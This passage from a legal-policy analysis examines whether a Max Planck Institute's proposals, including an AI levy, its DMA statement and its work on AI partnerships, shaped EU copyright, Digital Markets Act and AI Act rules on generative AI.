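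Other legal scholars have proposed similar payments. At the same conference, Senftleben (2025) called for a levy on offering and using generative AI, in exchange for giving developers free access to all works. Katharina de la Durantaye has proposed a levy that collecting societies would distribute. In *GenKI Position Paper on Remuneration*, Kreutzer calls for a separate compensation mechanism because he thinks neither bans nor existing copyright law can solve the problem. So if the EU adopts an AI levy, a general resemblance to Drexl's proposal will not be enough to show that it came from him.

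### Parliament's resolution and the Commission's review

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution asking the Commission to reform copyright law. It was based on Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), whose rapporteur was the German member Axel Voss. According to *Intellectual property*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, Parliament wants the EU Intellectual Property Office to manage a list of opt-outs and support voluntary licensing in each sector.

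The committee's version also called for fair remuneration, as IPPT's *EU-Report and motion on copyright and generative AI* (2026) noted. In *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright*, the think tank Open Future had criticised Voss's first draft for offering little guidance on how such payment should work. Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026) found that the adopted text had made progress on payment and transparency, but not enough.

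Parliament and Drexl both want authors to earn something from AI, but that demand is too common to be evidence that he influenced the resolution. Voluntary licensing also differs from Drexl's levy. It requires a rightsholder who can grant or refuse permission, whereas the levy would pay authors even if they had sold their rights or no developer had used their works. Drexl presented the levy four months before the vote, so influence was possible. His 2026 paper came after the vote and started from Parliament's call for reform.

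In 2026 the Commission called for evidence for both the review of the directive and a new legislative proposal, expected in the first quarter of 2027. It acknowledged that rightsholders have difficulty controlling and licensing their works for AI, and listed mediation and arbitration among its options. The institute issued its own statement in June 2026, too late to influence Parliament's resolution but well before the Commission's proposal is due.

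### Objections from authors and industry

Initiative Urheberrecht and the industry association Bitkom each discuss payment for AI in general, and neither mentions Drexl in its 2026 paper. Their objections therefore apply to his levy only where it has the features they criticise.

Initiative Urheberrecht wants individual licensing wherever it is practicable. It also wants a direct payment to authors and performers that they cannot sign away, because many of them have already transferred their rights. Collecting societies would manage this payment, as in Drexl's plan. However, the alliance opposes new exceptions for AI training, including the one he would combine with the levy. Many of its illustrators and composers do not want AI companies to use their works, even for money.

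The alliance also rejects flat fees and single payments. It wants AI companies to pay more the more their services replace human work, measured for example by the number of images a service generates or the revenue it earns from them. Drexl wants a continuing share of revenue, so the objection to single payments does not apply to his proposal. The objection to flat fees may apply, because a translation service and an equally profitable coding assistant could owe the same amount even if one replaced far more authors. Drexl left open whether to distinguish between professions and sectors.

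Bitkom's *Update on AI & Copyright* defends the opt-out and opposes blanket remuneration. It argues that compulsory payment for training would burden small companies, drive AI development out of Europe and extend EU rules to training abroad. These arguments are stronger against a fee on training than against Drexl's levy, because a company could not escape the levy by moving its training to another country. Small companies would still have to calculate and pay the levy, but a share of revenue would cost them less than a fixed fee.

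Bitkom's other objections apply more directly. It warns that levies are expensive to administer, that it is often unclear how the money is distributed, and that developers who already hold licences could pay twice. Drexl could reply that a licence fee pays for the use of a work, while the levy compensates authors for lost markets. But developers would still pay both, and Drexl has not specified a levy rate or a deduction for licence fees.

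Bitkom's view of mining itself is close to the institute's 2017 position. Bitkom calls mining "reading data with machines" and argues that analysing lawfully accessed information does not infringe copyright. But it accepts the opt-out as a fair compromise, whereas Hilty and Richter wanted no opt-out.

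## The Digital Markets Act and the AI Act

Copyright law determines whether a developer may copy works to train a model. Developers also need data that large platforms hold, and they often have to reach users through a competitor's phones, browsers and search engines. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) affects access to both the data and the users, although lawmakers agreed on it before ChatGPT appeared.

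The DMA applies to gatekeepers, which the Commission designates because they run very large "core platform services" such as search engines, app stores and operating systems. A service normally qualifies if it has at least 45 million end users and 10,000 business users in the EU. The think tank Bruegel (2023) traces the obligations to past and current competition cases. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of rivals, and it must give competing search engines access to some of its search data on fair terms. It also needs consent to combine personal data from different services, so Google must ask before it combines someone's YouTube history with their searches, even if it only wants to improve an AI model.

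### The statement of May 2023

Drexl and colleagues accepted in the statement that the EU needed uniform rules and central enforcement. They worried mainly that the DMA could displace too much national law and leave the largest companies with fewer duties than their smaller competitors. The statement came so late that it could affect only the law's application and review.

This worry comes from three paragraphs of Article 1 of the DMA. Paragraph 5 stops member states from imposing further obligations on gatekeepers to make markets fair and contestable, meaning open to competitors. Paragraph 6 leaves competition law in force, including some stricter national rules on the conduct of individual companies. Paragraph 7 bars national authorities from contradicting the Commission's decisions under the DMA.

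Suppose a member state requires all online marketplaces to give sellers a month's notice before raising fees. The DMA's goal of "fair" markets is broad, so a court might decide that this law pursues the same goal and cannot apply to gatekeepers. Amazon could then raise its fees without notice, while a small marketplace would still have to give a month's notice.

Jörg Hoffmann, who co-wrote the statement, summarised the recommendations in *How to implement the DMA in order to attain its goals* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2023). He wanted a narrow reading of paragraph 5 and the broadest possible reading of paragraph 6, so that national competition law would continue to apply.

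The statement also identified gaps in enforcement. Only the Commission can rule that a gatekeeper has broken the DMA and impose a penalty. A national authority may investigate on its own territory if national law allows, but must stop once the Commission opens proceedings. Franck (2025), in *Implementing and Enforcing the EU's Digital Gatekeeper Regulation*, cites the statement when he argues for using national authorities' knowledge of local markets and their contacts with companies there.

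Companies and users might also enforce the DMA by suing a gatekeeper in a national court. The institute found it unclear what role such lawsuits would play, and Hoffmann considered them essential. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright noted in *Private enforcement of the Digital Markets Act* that EU law has a directive on damages claims under competition law but nothing similar for the DMA. The rules for a claim therefore vary by country.

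### Traces in the law and its enforcement

The Commission adopted its first implementing regulation for the DMA on 14 April 2023, before the institute issued its statement, so the statement cannot have influenced it. The institute later welcomed the regulation.

Andreas Schwab, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the DMA, invited Rupprecht Podszun, a researcher with ties to the institute, and five other academics to discuss the proposal with the internal market committee. Heinrich Heine University in Düsseldorf presented Podszun as the director of its own competition law institute. He was also a research fellow of the Max Planck Institute in April 2022, when he gave written evidence to the German parliament. He stated in that evidence, *Wettbewerb in der digitalisierten Wirtschaft* (Podszun, 2022), that the views were only his own. His appearance in Brussels is therefore not evidence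 that the institute influenced the DMA.

German law later moved in the direction Podszun had advised. He had asked legislators to let the Federal Cartel Office, Germany's competition authority, help the Commission enforce the DMA, and to make private lawsuits easier. Germany gave the office powers to investigate and was the first member state to propose specific rules for private DMA claims, which it did before the institute published its statement.

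These ideas also had more powerful supporters. France, Germany and the Netherlands called for private enforcement in May 2021, and national competition authorities stressed its deterrent effect a month later, according to Verfassungsblog's *Private enforcement and the Digital Markets Act*. In September 2021 the three governments also proposed letting the Commission refer cases to national authorities. Parliament and Council gave those authorities only the power to investigate.

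Enforcement has since been much more centralised than Hoffmann wanted. In March 2024 the Commission opened its first non-compliance investigations, against Apple, Alphabet and Meta (Podszun 2024, *DMA AI IKK*). According to Franck, the Commission expressly mentioned in its opening decisions that national authorities lose their investigative powers in such cases. He also thinks that national authorities have little incentive to start an investigation, because they cannot decide the case and the Commission can take it over without consulting them.

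### The dispute over national rules

Other scholars had raised the problem of overlapping laws before the institute recommended a solution. Brook and Eben (2022) described a controversy over what would happen to national rules similar to the DMA. Two months before the statement, Blockx (2023), in *The expected impact of the DMA on the antitrust enforcement*, predicted tension between the DMA and new national prohibitions, depending on how paragraphs 5 and 6 were interpreted.

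The most important national rule is section 19a of the German Competition Act, in force since January 2021. It allows the Federal Cartel Office to prohibit certain practices by large digital companies, and the office has designated Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft under the rule.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US think tank, takes the opposite view to the institute. In *German Big Tech Actions Undermine the DMA* (ICLE, 2023), it cited the concern that Article 1 might leave in place every national rule the Commission had identified as a source of fragmentation. A company could then face one set of duties from the EU and another from Germany's Federal Cartel Office, even though the DMA was supposed to create a single set.

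Podszun argued that section 19a could apply alongside the DMA because section 19a is competition law. The office examines each company individually, and the company can justify its conduct, whereas the DMA's duties apply automatically. Franck also sees a complementary role for section 19a but calls it the functional equivalent of the DMA. Critics therefore have a reasonable point, since two laws with the same function can conflict even if one is formally competition law.

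The German rule may be useful for AI because it covers any activity of a designated company, however small the activity. The office could act against such a company's new chatbot long before it had 45 million users. By December 2024 the office had started seven proceedings under section 19a, some of them before the DMA applied, and had closed three fully or partly after companies made commitments or changed their behaviour. The DMA has not made the German rule useless, though the institute's warning might have suggested it would. But the survival of one competition rule is little evidence about national laws outside competition law.

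### Partnerships between AI companies

Josef Drexl and his institute colleague Daria Kim have since applied competition law to AI more directly in a chapter of *Navigating the (Legal) Challenges of the Artificial Intelligence Era*, edited by Arezzo (2026). Martin Senftleben wrote a chapter on the AI Act and copyright for the same volume.

*AI Innovation Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Drexl and Kim, 2026) examines partnerships such as those between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, and Google and Anthropic, according to Drexl and Kim's summary of the chapter. The smaller company gets money and computing power, and its partner may demand influence over how it licenses its models. Suppose a start-up plans to publish a model for anyone to use, but its cloud provider makes it keep the model closed. Drexl and Kim ask whether this could break competition law.

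They reject a general presumption in favour of open models and would instead protect a start-up's freedom to choose. Openness can help other developers, but large companies can also use it strategically, and a start-up may have good reasons to keep its model closed. Their argument draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that competition is a way of discovering what works, which requires that companies can try different strategies.

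Drexl and Kim consider existing law too limited for this. The UK's competition authority examined two of Microsoft's partnerships under merger rules and let both proceed because they did not meet the definition of a merger. Drexl and Kim therefore argue for a reform of the DMA and possibly a new competition instrument. In *The Dilemma of AI Alliances* (2025), the institute more cautiously called such a reform "worth considering". The evidence for reform is also limited because most contract terms are confidential, as Drexl and Kim acknowledge.

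In its first review of the DMA, the Commission asked for comments on the list of core platform services. ICLE opposed adding AI to the list, arguing that AI is a collection of different technologies, not one service. This objection only partly applies to Drexl and Kim, who are concerned about a small developer's dependence on a large partner. The institute's public list of opinions, which runs from September 2021 to August 2026, includes only one statement on the DMA, from May 2023, and no submission to the review.

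### The AI Act's risk rules

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets safety requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The same list, which runs up to *Who Gets Paid When AI Writes and Draws?* (2026), contains no statement on these rules. After its April 2021 statement on AI and intellectual property, the institute discussed whether an AI system can be an inventor and how competition rules on technology licences should treat AI models.

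In *Interactions Between Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property Law*, the institute's researchers prioritized access to training data, which they considered more urgent than new rights in AI output. They mentioned the AI Act mainly as a subject for future work, saying that research on how it interacts with intellectual property would be "very timely". Neither source indicates that the institute tried to influence the risk rules.

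### Copyright duties for model providers

The AI Act also imposes two copyright duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks. Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-out from text and data mining. Article 53(1)(d) requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, based on a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (Wolters Kluwer) quotes both provisions.

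The duties took effect in August 2025, and enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026. Lawmakers kept that date despite industry requests for more time, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) explains that the AI Office can act against a provider that neglects these duties, but does not decide whether the provider has infringed copyright. An author who wants damages still has to go to court.

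The duties do not cover organisations that only compile datasets, as Quintais (2025) points out in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*. LAION, for example, would not have to publish a summary just for collecting links to images, but a company that used them to train a general-purpose model would.

In April 2023, authors' and performers' organisations publicly demanded that the AI Act include safeguards for generative AI. In its account of its AI research, the institute mentions an attempt to add a copyright provision but does not claim any part in it. On this evidence, rightsholders have a much stronger claim than the institute to have influenced Article 53.

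### Training outside the EU

Suppose a developer copies a German newspaper's articles in Japan, where the law allows this for AI training, and ignores the newspaper's opt-out. The copying does not infringe German copyright, because copyright law applies country by country, but the developer may still violate the AI Act when it offers a model trained on the articles in Germany.

Recital 106, part of the AI Act's introductory text, extends the duty to have a copyright policy to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the model was trained. Lawmakers apparently wanted to prevent a "race to the bottom" in AI training, according to Freshfields' *The AI Act calling for global compliance with EU copyright*. Without this rule, a company that trained in Europe and respected opt-outs would be at a disadvantage to one that trained elsewhere.

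Quintais questions whether the Act can extend copyright obligations in this way. A recital helps interpret a law but cannot normally create a duty by itself. He suggested deleting the recital, as MLex reported in *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality can a fix* (2025). Meta and Google supported the research project, although Quintais says he worked independently. On the day his paper appeared, creative organisations asked lawmakers for stronger safeguards.

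Legal scholars also disagree about what happens if a provider breaks the rules. Senftleben, in Arezzo's volume, describes the Act as a market ban on systems whose training did not follow EU copyright policy. Peukert (2026) argues that companies may sell models in the EU even if they trained them on unlicensed content. The two views are partly compatible, because content can be unlicensed without its owner having opted out.

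### Too little information or too much work?

In July 2025 the Commission published the template for the training summary and a code of practice that model providers can sign to show how they comply. Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) criticised the documents from a pro-innovation standpoint. For scraped websites, the template requires only a list of the most relevant domains, so providers can omit small publishers. An illustrator with a personal website may never learn from a summary whether a company used her pictures.

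Rightsholders want more than this. The British Copyright Council's *BCC review of European Parliament report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* welcomed Parliament's call for transparency "at a granular level". The European Writers' Council complained that authors lacked effective instruments to enforce their rights. Parliament found current law insufficient in a resolution adopted by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to its *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*.

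Developers and their allies worry that copyright rules will burden AI development. Bruegel argues that negotiating with millions of small websites could cost more than the licences are worth, and that opt-outs reduce the data available for better models. EARE, an alliance of research and technology organisations, warned that new rules would create more uncertainty for researchers and start-ups. Bitkom points out that European companies receive 6 per cent of global AI funding, compared with 61 per cent for the United States. These figures do not measure how much copyright law contributes to the gap.

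The code is also meant to protect publishers that depend on search engines. A news publisher may hesitate to block Google's AI training if it fears losing its place in Google's search results, so under the code, a provider that respects an opt-out should not make the publisher's site harder to find. This copyright rule addresses market power, which the DMA is supposed to control. Bruegel objects that the rule leaves AI services with less information than people can find through a search engine.

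The institute's list of opinions includes no submission on the code, the template or the Commission's guidelines, and Bruegel cites no institute work in its analysis of them. The institute could have influenced them in ways that went unrecorded, but there is no evidence that it did.

The institute's position on the underlying dispute became clearer in its June 2026 statement on copyright and generative AI. Drexl, Kateryna Militsyna and Gil Dagan proposed that the law permit AI training on freely accessible internet content in return for fair compensation, and recommended voluntary licences for other content. They also wanted companies that earn money from AI-generated texts, images or music to share the revenue with creators, for example through collecting societies.

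This differs from the institute's 2017 advice, which would have allowed mining without any general payment. If the law permitted paid training on public websites regardless of an opt-out, providers would no longer need to search those sites for opt-outs under Article 53. Like Drexl's levy, a payment on AI output could also apply to models trained outside the EU.
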